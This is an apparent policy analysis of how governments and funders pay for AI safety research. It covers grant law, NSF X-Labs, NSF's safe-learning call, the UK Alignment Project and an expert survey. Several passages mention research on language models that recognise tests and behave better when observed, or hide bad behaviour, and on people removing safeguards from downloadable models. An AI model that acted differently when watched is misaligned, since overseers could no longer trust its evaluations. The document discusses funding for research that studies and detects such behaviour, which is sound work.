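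Grants could do harm if the safety research they pay for also makes AI systems more powerful. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published the method in 2017 as a way to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and it remains central to the leading systems. This research helped make AI a commercial success, which intensified the race between developers.

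Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings, for example, might help people both to supervise it and to build riskier applications. The overlap also makes "safety-washing" possible, where a company describes ordinary progress as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and others, which examines whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. A more capable model may score better on a safety test simply because it understands the questions better.

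Some safety work adds little to what a model can do. Blomquist and colleagues give as examples tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and mechanisms for shutting a system down. They find alignment research and reliability improvements harder to separate from capabilities. They list evaluation in both groups, because only some evaluations need sophisticated AI reasoning. A funder therefore has to look at the particular project, and not just its field, to judge how much it would add to capabilities.

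Commercial incentives also weaken the objection. If a project would make a model noticeably more capable, its developer has a strong reason to pay for it, so the project has a weak case for public funding. A grant programme that selects research with little product value will avoid much of the problem but not all of it, because researchers cannot always foresee how others will use their work.

Safety research that also makes models more capable is a mistake only if the added capability increases risk by more than the research reduces it. Training with human feedback is hard to judge because it makes models more capable, but companies also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

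### Best effort and weakest effort

Even a well-chosen grant may leave the public no safer, because a team can discover a method that developers then ignore. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount may instead depend on the largest single contribution (a "best-shot" good) or the smallest (a "weakest-link" good). If three developers make efforts of 9, 5 and 2, the amount is 16 under the traditional assumption, 9 for a best-shot good and 2 for a weakest-link good.

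Discovering a safety method is roughly a best-shot good. Once one team finds a method that works, everyone can use it, and weaker methods add little. This gives each developer a strong reason to wait for somebody else to succeed. In theory, free riding is greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments.

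That is a good argument for grants. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that for best-shot problems, funders should concentrate resources on the key technical challenges and make sure solutions can spread. But research is unpredictable, so there is still a reason to back several teams.

Adoption of safeguards is closer to a weakest-link good. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the downloadable model with the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards on the others make little difference.

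Partial adoption does more good against accidents. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6 per cent. If nine of them adopt a method that cuts their own risk to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 1.9 per cent, and the tenth developer accounts for about half of that. If the tenth adopts the method too, the overall chance falls to 1.0 per cent.

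A grant can do little about that developer, because its terms do not bind a company that never applied for the money. It can pay for working code that makes the method cheaper to adopt. The experiments offer only limited reassurance because the incentives differ. In a weakest-link game, whoever contributes least lowers everyone's reward, including their own. A developer that skips a costly safety method may win customers by moving faster, while most of the harm from an accident falls on other people. Rules can require adoption, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules.

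### A good that crosses borders

American taxpayers pay for NSF grants, but the methods that grantees publish work just as well in other countries. If NSF counts only the benefits to Americans, it will fund less safety research than would be worthwhile for the world as a whole.

A single country may still find it worthwhile to fund safety research. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. If a result costs $9 million and is worth $12 million to the United States, the country gains by funding it, even if foreigners get another $20 million of benefit without paying. But rivalry between states works against openness, because a government may withhold a technique that would make everyone safer if it fears the technique would also help a competitor build stronger systems.

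Blomquist and colleagues conclude that much of the knowledge from safety research has the features of a public good, but some of the tools and resources behind it do not. They do not recommend a particular policy, but they think treating AI safety as a global public good could help justify public investment and international coordination. In their view, it could also blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems, and developing countries might see safety requirements as a barrier to their growth.

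Companies might invest less in safety research if they had to pay for it and then share the results. This is a better argument against forcing companies to publish work they funded themselves than against grants that require publication. When the government pays for the research, a duty to publish weakens a company's incentive to do it much less.

### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

Trout considers public grants essential for exploratory safety research and also proposes compulsory insurance. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so may have a stake in that proposal, although the company did not fund the study.

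Under the proposal, the few developers of the most advanced models would have to insure themselves against specified catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. They could not satisfy the rule with a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that the market will not provide cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they did not, it could force the insurance industry to offer joint cover.

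An insurer that faced losses this large would have a reason to pay for safety research. If one mutual insurer covered all the leading developers, most of the benefit would go to the companies that paid. In the three-developer example, each would contribute its $3 million through its premiums, and none could use the research without paying.

The mutual insurer could also require developers to adopt proven methods, which a grant cannot do, by refusing to cover those that didn't. However, only developers subject to the law would need its cover. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Their mutual insurer requires them to belong to the inspection institute they founded after Three Mile Island, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums.

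A mutual might, however, share its research only with its members, which would make the research a club good that a small developer or a university outside the mutual could not use. A monopoly insurer might also avoid research that raised the industry's standards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so higher standards could expose the insurer's customers to more claims.

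Insurers also have a mixed record with unfamiliar disasters. They did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, though Trout replies that governments did not either.

Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products. Insurers might therefore not fund some of the most ambitious safety research, such as attempts to build general AI systems with mathematically proven guarantees.

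## Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

A government can fund safety research through agreements other than grants. US federal agencies mostly pay outsiders for research through four kinds of agreement, which officials call instruments: grants, procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions. With a procurement contract, an agency buys goods or services for the government's own direct benefit or use. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. An other transaction is an agreement, made under a special statute, that is none of the other three.

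Procurement contracts account for about a third of the roughly $130 billion the federal government spends on R&D each year, according to *Workload and R&D procurement* (2022). Grants, cooperative agreements and the government's own research make up the rest.

Whether an agency uses a grant, a cooperative agreement or a contract affects who decides what to study and whether a team gets paid for an experiment that fails. Agencies cannot choose freely among the three, because a 1977 law limits when they may award a grant.

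### The confusion that Congress wanted to end

For years, federal agencies had no common rule for when to use a grant and when to use a contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, recounts in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) that a Senate committee found this caused two problems. Some agencies awarded grants to avoid procurement requirements, and genuine grants came with needless red tape. For example, an agency that wanted a particular university to check its software could call the payment a grant and skip the competition required for a purchase. A chemist with a real research grant might have to fill in forms designed for government suppliers.

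Congress responded with the *Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977*, which became law on 3 February 1978. Congress found that uncertainty about the meaning of "contract", "grant" and "cooperative agreement" was causing confusion and waste for agencies and recipients. The Act ties each term to a type of relationship, and an agency must use the instrument that matches the relationship, even if an older statute uses a different term.

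In *Agencies Need Better Guidance for Choosing Among Contracts, Grants, and Cooperative Agreements* (1981), GAO reported that agencies were still choosing the wrong instrument after the Act passed, and it asked OMB to clarify its guidance. OMB's guidance of August 1978 was still in effect when GAO published its manual in 2006.

### The principal purpose test

The test is now part of the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). An agency can work through it in three steps:

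1. It checks that a statute allows it to give assistance, meaning a grant or a cooperative agreement. The Commerce Department's *Financial Assistance or Procurement* explains that an agency can buy what it needs for its mission without special permission, but needs specific authority from Congress to assist somebody else.
2. It identifies the principal purpose of the agreement. If it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, it must use a procurement contract. If it mainly wants to support a public purpose that Congress has authorized, it normally gives assistance.
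3. If it is giving assistance, it considers whether it expects to be substantially involved in the work. If so, it uses a cooperative agreement, and if not, a grant.

An agency may decide case by case to use a contract even when its main purpose is to support the public, but it may not use a grant to buy something for itself unless OMB or another statute exempts it. An official who is unsure which to use is therefore legally safer with a contract, even when a grant would suit the researchers better.

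The Act does not define substantial involvement. The Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) explains in *Grants/Contracts Differences* that in research it usually means a federal employee either takes an active part in the work or manages how resources are divided among sub-projects. If an agency scientist helped the language-model team choose which models to test and then analysed the results, the award should be a cooperative agreement. Reading the team's annual reports would not count as substantial involvement, because agencies must oversee all their grants.

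The Senate committee also had in mind applied research in which an agency might need to redirect one project because of its connections with others. Such redirection could suit safety research. If one team finds that a certain kind of test no longer works on the newest models, an agency that funds five teams may not want the other four to spend another year on it.

### Other transactions and NSF's X-Labs

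Other transactions fall outside the test because Congress authorized them separately. Under the U.S. Code, NSF's director may make certain awards as "grants, contracts, cooperative agreements, cash prizes, and other transactions". Congress would have had no reason to list other transactions if they had to meet the definition of a grant or a contract.

According to NSF's *Other Arrangements/Transactions Guide* (2024), an "other transaction" may lawfully be used to assist someone, acquire something, or both, so its purpose cannot distinguish it from a grant or contract. An agreement is an other transaction because a statute lets the agency make one and the agency has chosen to do so. The regulations for contracts and grants, including the Uniform Guidance, generally do not apply, and the two sides can negotiate nearly all the terms.

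NSF is using this power for X-Labs, independent research teams outside traditional institutions. It announced the programme in May 2026, with $1.5 billion over ten years. That averages $150 million a year, enough for only three teams at the maximum of $50 million a year each, so most teams will have to be smaller or stop early.

Under NSF's call for proposals, the agency chooses a topic, and each team proposes a mission within it. In Phase 0, which lasts 9 to 12 months, a team gets up to $1.5 million to refine its plans. NSF then decides which teams may enter Phase 1, which lasts two to three years. The agency pays for a milestone only after the team has documented the work and NSF has accepted it.

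Suppose a Phase 1 team has a $20 million plan, with $4 million for regular reports and meetings and $4 million for each of four technical milestones. If it reaches two milestones, it receives $12 million. A grant would normally have covered the full $20 million of permitted costs, whether or not the experiments worked. NSF expects even good teams to miss some ambitious milestones, and a team can advance to Phase 2 without reaching them all.

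Milestone payments could discourage risky safety research, depending largely on how the milestones are worded. A team that must produce a training method that stops models from recognising tests would be paid nothing if no such method exists. If the milestone were to try three methods on five models and measure the effect, the team would be paid even for a useful negative result. NSF wants milestones to show measurable progress towards the mission, so it might not accept many that only require testing methods and measuring their effects.

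X-Labs also suit some safety projects better than others. In September, NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems, which could include the car that detects fog. A team that mainly wanted to build a public testing facility would have more trouble, because the solicitation excludes proposals that focus primarily on a testbed. It also excludes technologies that already attract substantial private investment. Senior staff must normally work for the lab full time by the start of Phase 1, and no parent institution may control the lab's budget, hiring or inventions. A university can host a team during Phase 0, but a professor could not usually run an X-Lab alongside a normal teaching job.

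On 7 December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to select the first seven teams for Phase 0 awards. The teams work on scientific instruments, the first of five topics for 2026 and 2027. One is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The legal authority for X-Labs looks sound but limited. The solicitation cites 42 U.S.C. § 19116 (section 10396 of the CHIPS and Science Act), which covers only the work of NSF's technology directorate, the directorate that runs X-Labs. NSF describes that work as including "use-inspired" research, meaning research with a practical application in view, and this is what NSF seeks in the solicitation. A purely theoretical study of AI safety would fit less easily. For such a study, NSF could instead consider its older power to make "other arrangements", which covers science and engineering generally, but the National Science Board, NSF's governing body,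 must approve the largest awards in advance.

An agency could use an other transaction simply because the rules for contracts or grants were inconvenient, a risk Congress would have recognized in 1977. NSF tries to limit this by telling its staff to record their reasons for using one, hold competitions as far as practicable and use the instrument for only a small number of projects. GAO can also step in if an agency exceeds its authority. In its 2018 *Oracle America* decision, it upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud-computing deal because the Army had not met the statutory conditions for such a deal.

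### The four instruments compared

The table gives the usual position under each instrument. The terms of an individual award may differ.

| | Who sets the task | What the team owes if the research fails | How far the agency steers | Who hears disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant** | The applicant, within the funding notice | An honest effort, reports and proper use of the money | It oversees but does not take part | No formal protest process for losing applicants; courts hear some disputes over awards |
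| **Cooperative agreement** | The applicant, often with the agency | The same as for a grant | It helps to direct or carry out the work | The same as for a grant |
| **Procurement contract** | The agency | The promised product or, under some contracts, best efforts within an agreed cost | It writes the specification, inspects the work and approves changes | GAO hears protests from losing bidders; agency boards and the Court of Federal Claims hear contractors' claims |
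| **Other transaction** | Negotiable; X-Labs teams propose a mission within NSF's topic | Negotiable; an X-Lab gets no payment for a missed milestone | Negotiable; NSF accepts milestones and decides which X-Labs continue | Whoever the agreement names; possibly the Court of Federal Claims |

The consequences of failure differ between the instruments, which is especially important for research. The University of Florida's *Grants, Cooperative Agreements, and Contracts* advises staff that the government takes no legal action if a grant does not achieve its objectives. The university must still spend the money on the authorized work and account for it.

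The type of contract determines what a contractor must deliver, as OSTI notes in its comparison. If an agency agrees to reimburse costs, the contractor usually promises only its best efforts within the estimated cost, whereas a contractor that agrees to a fixed price for a working product takes the risk that no such product is possible. The same comparison lists non-performance of a contract only as default, which is too simple for research because contractors' obligations differ in this way.

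Contracts also have the most developed system for disputes. A losing bidder usually has 10 days to protest to GAO after learning of the problem. If an agency rejects a contractor's claim, the contractor has 90 days to appeal to an agency board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, according to OpenGrants' *What is the difference between a grant and a contract?*

Grant recipients can have claims against the government, though OSTI's comparison also suggests that they have none. GAO explains that the government must pay a recipient that does what it promised and incurs permitted costs. Some courts have described grants as hybrids of contract and statute. They have applied contract law to some disputes, but in disputes about a statute or regulation, they have asked only whether the agency abused its discretion.

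A researcher with a grant may have less protection from unclear wording than a contractor. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it. In *Bennett v. Kentucky Department of Education* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to do this for a federal grant, because grant programmes carry out policies set by Congress and are not ordinary bargains. A researcher could not count on a court to read a vague publication clause in a grant in their favour. But that case was about education money for a state, so a court might not apply it to a research grant.

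### Hard cases

Suppose the university's language-model team builds its test. A federal agency plans to use it, and anyone may download it.

Two GAO decisions support different answers. In 1982, GAO let the Energy Department use a cooperative agreement to have a company design and build a prototype solar engine. The government would eventually have uses for the technology, but the department mainly wanted to encourage its development and get it to market early. In 1986, GAO required a contract for a study of the risks and benefits of certain pesticides, which was intended for federal regulators.

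The language-model test is like the solar engine if the agency mainly wants developers everywhere to test their models better, and like the pesticide study if the agency mainly needs the test to do its own job. Under the law, the answer depends on the agency's purpose, not on how many people benefit, so making the test free to download does not settle the question.

This distinction is harder to apply to knowledge than to office furniture. A published test, unlike a desk, is non-rival, so an agency's officials may sincerely want both to use it and to share it. They still have to decide which purpose is the principal one.

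The project's history may help show whether a grant is appropriate. A grant is easy to defend if the university proposed the test in an open competition for research on AI evaluation, but harder to defend if the agency specified the test because it had a legal duty to assess models. In 1994, GAO decided that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, should have used a contract for a survey. The survey helped the office with a statutory duty, and the office had significant influence over the arrangements.

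That decision shows that substantial agency involvement makes an award a cooperative agreement when the purpose is public, but heavy influence can also be a sign that the agency is acting as a customer. If the money comes from more than one programme, the agency may be able to avoid the problem by splitting the project into a grant for the public test and a contract for a version adapted to its own computers.

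An agency that pays for an evaluation of a company's model needs a contract if it wants to know whether to buy the model or whether the company has broken a rule. If a university wants to study the same model to test a new evaluation method, a grant is appropriate, even though agency officials will be interested in the paper.

The case is more complicated if the agency pays a testing organization to evaluate models for small developers. In 1982, GAO objected when the Department of Housing and Urban Development used a cooperative agreement to pay a nonprofit to advise some of its grant recipients. The department had authority to assist the recipients but not the nonprofit, so it was really buying the nonprofit's services. Yet in 1979, GAO had let the Commerce Department award a grant to an organization that advised minority-owned businesses. To award a grant for such testing, an agency would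 therefore need a statute that lets it support the testing organization as well as the developers.

Competitors can also challenge the choice. In *Chem Service v. Environmental Monitoring Systems Laboratory* (1993), a federal appeals court allowed a company to argue that a research agreement between the Environmental Protection Agency and another private laboratory was really a procurement contract, which the agency should have opened to competition. A company that sells AI evaluations might make the same argument about a grant to a university.

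A defence agency that funds open-ended research presents a different difficulty. The deciding question is whether the agency is acquiring something for its own direct use. A public purpose is not enough to justify a grant, because national defence is a standard example of a public good, and everything a defence agency buys could be said to serve it. The test would then allow grants even for ordinary purchases such as boots.

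If a statute allows it, an agency can use a grant to fund a mathematician who studies why neural networks fail on unfamiliar data, publishes the results and owes the agency only reports. Nelson's point that nobody can predict the uses of basic research supports this choice, because an agency that doesn't know what it will get can hardly be buying it for a particular use. If the agency asks for the same mathematics to certify a particular drone, it needs a contract. Agencies must also use contracts to buy classified work, according to OSTI's comparison.

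### How much the instrument matters

One reason to prefer grants for safety research is that publication is usually the default. OSTI describes it as "encouraged" under grants, whereas contracts may restrict it. Research plans are also easier to change under a grant. If the language-model team discovers that models recognize tests by an unexpected cue, it can often pursue the discovery within the project's general aims. A contract for a specified test may need a formal modification before the team can do other work, and the agency may prefer the test it ordered.

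Publication is not part of the principal purpose test. An agency can write a contract that leaves researchers free to publish everything, or attach a condition to a grant that makes them ask permission. Some terms can also be the same across instruments. Under the U.S. Code, for example, agencies can give a university ownership of research equipment bought under a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. In an other transaction, NSF staff can borrow clauses from either the contract rules or the grant rules.

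OSTI warns that some requirements could convert a grant into a contract, which limits the controls an agency can add. If an agency reserved the results for its own use, for instance, it would struggle to argue that it was mainly supporting a public purpose. A restriction meant to keep dangerous information from criminals would be easier to reconcile with a grant, because it would protect the public.

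The funding instrument also determines which rules apply. OMB's proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance is aimed at grants and cooperative agreements. Its limits on publication fees would not automatically apply to an X-Lab, and NSF could agree to pay those fees. But NSF could also negotiate tighter controls on publication than its ordinary grants contain. Other transactions must still comply with generally applicable executive orders.

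An award's clauses affect publication more than whether it is called a grant, cooperative agreement or contract. The label is a better guide to who chooses the research question and who bears the risk of failure. Grants therefore suit exploratory safety research, where the team often knows more than the agency about what to try and many attempts will fail. A contract makes more sense when an agency knows exactly which evaluation it needs and by when.

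### Evidence on the choice of instrument

The best-known direct comparison, *Public contracting for private innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2019), covers grants and cooperative agreements that federal agencies awarded to companies for R&D. It combines data on the awards with data on the technical expertise of government staff in particular places to examine whether agencies take more control when they have people nearby who understand the work.

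Agencies used cooperative agreements more often for early-stage projects and where their local scientists had relevant expertise. These agreements led to more patents than the grants did, even after the researchers adjusted for agencies not choosing instruments at random.

A plausible explanation is that the right to intervene is only useful to someone who can tell when a project is going wrong. An expert official can see that an early experiment failed for an interesting reason and suggest a better experiment, while an official without that knowledge may only add meetings and delays. If so, an agency should hire people who understand the research before it uses cooperative agreements for AI safety, and should probably stick to grants if it cannot hire them.

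The study is a less certain guide to university research. Companies have more reason to patent than universities do, and a safety team that publishes a free test may produce no patents at all. Official involvement could also affect a company that wants to sell a product differently from academics who want to publish something embarrassing to the government. Bruce and colleagues' adjustment for agencies' choices helps, but it cannot guarantee that they separated the effect of the agreement from the effect of having good scientists nearby.

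*Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) points out that US procurement contracts for research often carry an implicit promise of later sales. A company that shows superior technical ability may win the contract to supply the finished product without competing for it. A company that hopes to sell AI systems to the government therefore has a reason to spend some of its own money on the research. A safety test that anyone can use for free leads to no such sale, so an agency that orders one should expect to pay the full cost.

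## How funders choose which safety work is done

Grant applicants choose their research questions within limits set by the agency. Before anyone applies, the agency picks a topic, sets the eligibility rules and review criteria, and adds any restrictions. It later decides which proposals to fund. A safety project ruled out at any of these stages gets no money, however generous the grant's publication terms.

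### How a funding notice steers research

The topic of a grant is the funder's most obvious control, but eligibility rules and review criteria can matter just as much. If a funding notice is open only to American universities, a foreign laboratory cannot compete even if it invented the field's best method. Review criteria affect how teams design their projects. If reviewers give points for experiments on a working system, a team with a purely mathematical idea has to add an experiment or risk losing to a team that included one.

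Applicants cannot always tell whether a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO) is requiring something or suggesting it. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to make laser maps of building interiors. NIST asked applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and notify the people in the building. The review criteria did not repeat this request, but they included understanding of the programme's goals, so a careful applicant would guess that laser safety could affect the score.

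An agency that forgets to set a rule in the grant notice may find it hard to add one later. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave public housing officials money to reduce crime, and some of them bought security cameras. Reporters found that officials had used the cameras to watch tenants, in some cases with facial recognition, and to justify evictions. When members of Congress complained, HUD could do little because the officials had broken no rules, but it banned automated surveillance in future grants.

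### Few notices set rules for AI

Bateyko and Levy wanted to know how often agencies use funding notices to govern AI. They collected 40,514 notices that agencies outside defence and intelligence had posted between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the government's central website for grants. They searched the text for terms such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", which they took from White House guidance on AI, and found 633 matches. After reading these, they discarded notices that mentioned AI only incidentally, for example in a standard appendix. That left 407, which they sorted by what the agency wanted:

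| What the agency wanted | Notices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI or its applications | 124 | AI for managing traffic |
| Some other goal, with AI as a suggested tool | 109 | Identifying tenants at risk of eviction |
| Education and careers in AI | 108 | Apprenticeships in AI jobs |
| An AI product for immediate use | 60 | Software that finds faults in home heaters |
| Partnerships with AI businesses | 6 | Tools for responding to natural disasters |

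Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2 per cent, had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. The Energy Department asked applicants to say who would be responsible for AI work and what methods they would use. The National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, required teams building AI tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing. Other notices discouraged or banned AI. The Environmental Protection Agency would not pay for "black box concepts" like machine learning in a programme on water pollution, because it wanted predictions that people could explain.

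The other notices did not address the risks, even where they were plain. Twenty-five of the 407 concerned areas in which AI could affect people's rights, such as predicting which people on parole would reoffend. If a federal agency bought a high-impact system of this kind for itself, White House rules would require the agency to test it before use and assess its effect on civil rights. But the Biden administration expressly exempted grants from its version of the rules in 2024, and the Trump administration's replacement does not cover them either.

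This is good evidence that the agencies in the sample rarely set conditions on AI, but much weaker evidence about research grants. The sample underrepresents basic research because it does not include NSF or NIH, probably because they host their notices elsewhere. Agencies can also choose whether to upload the full text of a notice to Grants.gov, so the full text of other notices is missing too. The researchers left out general rules, such as those on data management, unless the agency said they applied to AI, so a notice with strict data rules could count as having no AI conditions.

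The study also doesn't measure support for safety research. Most of the nine notices restricted how people could use AI in a funded project, but an agency can fund safety research without such restrictions. In 2024, for example, the State Department offered a grant to reduce the risk of people using AI to design dangerous chemicals.

Grants don't always need terms on AI. Bateyko and Levy accept that AI may play too small a part in some projects to justify extra oversight. A mathematician studying neural networks on a university computer poses little danger, and more conditions would mostly add paperwork. The case for oversight was stronger for the HUD cameras because officials were using them on people who had no say in the matter.

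### NSF's call for safe learning systems

A funder can use a research call to specify which safety work it will support. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for making systems with machine-learning components safe "with high levels of confidence". NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. The programme's partners were Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation, neither of which is an AI company.

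Each team had to say in plain English what safety meant for its system and under what conditions the system would be safe. It also had to propose how to check this, through experiments or mathematical proof. Reviewers scored these parts of the proposal in addition to applying NSF's usual criteria, the potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. Larger projects also had to include experiments on a real system, and NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked them.

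The call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary task. This guarded against safety-washing. For example, a team could not qualify just by making a car's vision system more accurate on standard images.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Of the three university projects, the fog detector would have fitted the call very well, since NSF specifically wanted systems that could cope with unfamiliar conditions. The team studying downloadable models would probably have needed another funder, because it studies people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Yet that team has the better claim to public money, since companies have less reason to pay for its work.

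NSF's exclusion may not have been a mistake. An agency may leave a subject out of one call because another programme covers it, and a call that includes everything gives reviewers no basis for comparing proposals. But NSF did not base the exclusion on who could profit from the research, and an agency that wants to correct the market's neglect of safety has to consider that separately.

The language-model team's chances are harder to judge. The call mentioned systems that "competently" pursue unintended objectives, and methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. Both topics are close to the problem of a model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. However, in addition to producing a better test, the team would have to define a safety property and show how far a model satisfied it.

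NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme. Cooper (2024) reported that the money went to 11 projects, so the average award was about $1 million. NSF has since archived the call, whose last deadline was in January 2024.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two broad challenges: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. AISI listed research questions by discipline, from theoretical to experimental work, but also accepted ideas not on its list.

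The project began with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it, as do charities, investors and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

The two programmes made different choices on almost every point:

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | The Alignment Project |
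|---|---|---|
| **Planned or total money** | $20 million | Over £27 million |
| **Usual size of a grant** | Up to $1.5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| **Length** | Up to three or four years | 4 to 6 months if AISI paid directly; generally 6 to 24 months |
| **Who could apply** | US universities and non-profits | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
| **Subject** | Safety of systems that use machine learning, except security against adversaries | Preventing harm from misaligned AI |
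| **Role of outside funders** | They observed the review; NSF decided | Each could score proposals by its own criteria |

The Alignment Project suits the language-model team best. The team could study whether a model was hiding bad behaviour without proving that a whole system was safe. The fog-detector team might struggle, because a car that fails to recognize fog is unreliable rather than misaligned. AISI told applicants that work on vision models was eligible if they could show it was relevant to AI safety.

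UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required every application to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, a clear practical use and a capable team. AISI chose a shortlist using a short form, which allowed 500 words for the problem and 200 for the budget. It then gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, an AISI expert who helped improve the full proposal. The sponsor did not sit on the final panel, since an expert who had spent weeks on a proposal might defend it.

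More than 800 teams applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards, so about one applicant in thirteen succeeded. The short form saved applicants time. If every team had written a full proposal, and each took the 120 hours that NSF estimates for its own proposals, the total would have been at least 96,000 hours. For the 101 shortlisted teams, it would have been about 12,000, plus the time all applicants spent on the forms. But AISI rejected most applicants on the basis of a page or two, without individual feedback.

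The winners included economists from Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who will study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. A Stanford team will try to make training outcomes more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Funders in a small field will often face such overlaps, because the people best qualified to advise them also want to do the research. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest during assessment.

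### How terms affect who applies

Award terms also influence who applies. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. A large university can cover a researcher's salary for a month while it waits, but a two-person non-profit may not be able to. AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

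Companies could apply, but some of the private backers offered to buy shares in them instead of giving them grants. Investors want products that can earn money, which a free safety test may never do. This route therefore favours the research that the market is already most likely to fund.

Short projects can also be difficult for newcomers. UK AISI invited applications from people who were new to alignment, but ideally wanted projects to begin within two weeks of signing the agreement. An economist who has never worked on AI may need months to learn the field and hire an assistant, and might have no further funding after a year. AISI allowed later start dates and extra time for recruitment, but NSF's three- and four-year awards still gave newcomers a better chance to change direction, and could pay for most of a doctoral student's training.

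The number of applications shows plenty of demand for the money, but not how many researchers changed subject to get it. Some probably used the language of alignment to describe work they already wanted to do. To find out how far the programme redirected research, AISI would need to compare the winners' earlier and later work with that of similar applicants who narrowly missed out.

Researchers who wait for a second round also risk that it won't open. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had hired someone in preparation for the summer round would have had no round to apply to.

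### When AI companies help to pay

Companies that develop AI have an interest in which safety research gets done. They also gain from sharing its cost, and a joint fund such as the Alignment Project is one way to address the free-rider problem. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the total, and governments and charities supplied part of the rest.

According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's money did not influence how AISI selected projects, but paid for more of the proposals that had already passed expert review. This is plausible because OpenAI's involvement became public on the day AISI announced the winners.

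UK AISI told applicants to the programme that each funder could review and score proposals by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon, as backers since the launch, had this option from the start. Nothing on record suggests that they used it to block awkward research, and with so many other funders, one company's low score would not necessarily have ruled a proposal out. But an applicant who wanted to expose a weakness in a backer's model could reasonably have worried about how that backer would score the proposal.

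NSF's arrangement gave outside funders less power. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch the review and read unsigned assessments, but only NSF could make awards. The two funders' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. A British fund could adopt the same rules and still accept money from companies.

Companies can also influence research without scoring applications. AISI suggested that applicants look for ideas in research agendas from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers is a Google DeepMind scientist. This is sensible up to a point, because the companies know their systems best. But if most applicants start from these agendas, they may neglect questions the companies would rather avoid.

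### What safety experts would fund

An agency could ask a broad group of experts what to support. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so.

The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 on two questions. Importance was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability was whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise":

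promise = average importance × average tractability

Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25) out of a possible 25. Tests of whether models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second with 20.22. Tests for deception, scheming and awareness of being tested scored 20.19. These scores would be encouraging for the language-model team.

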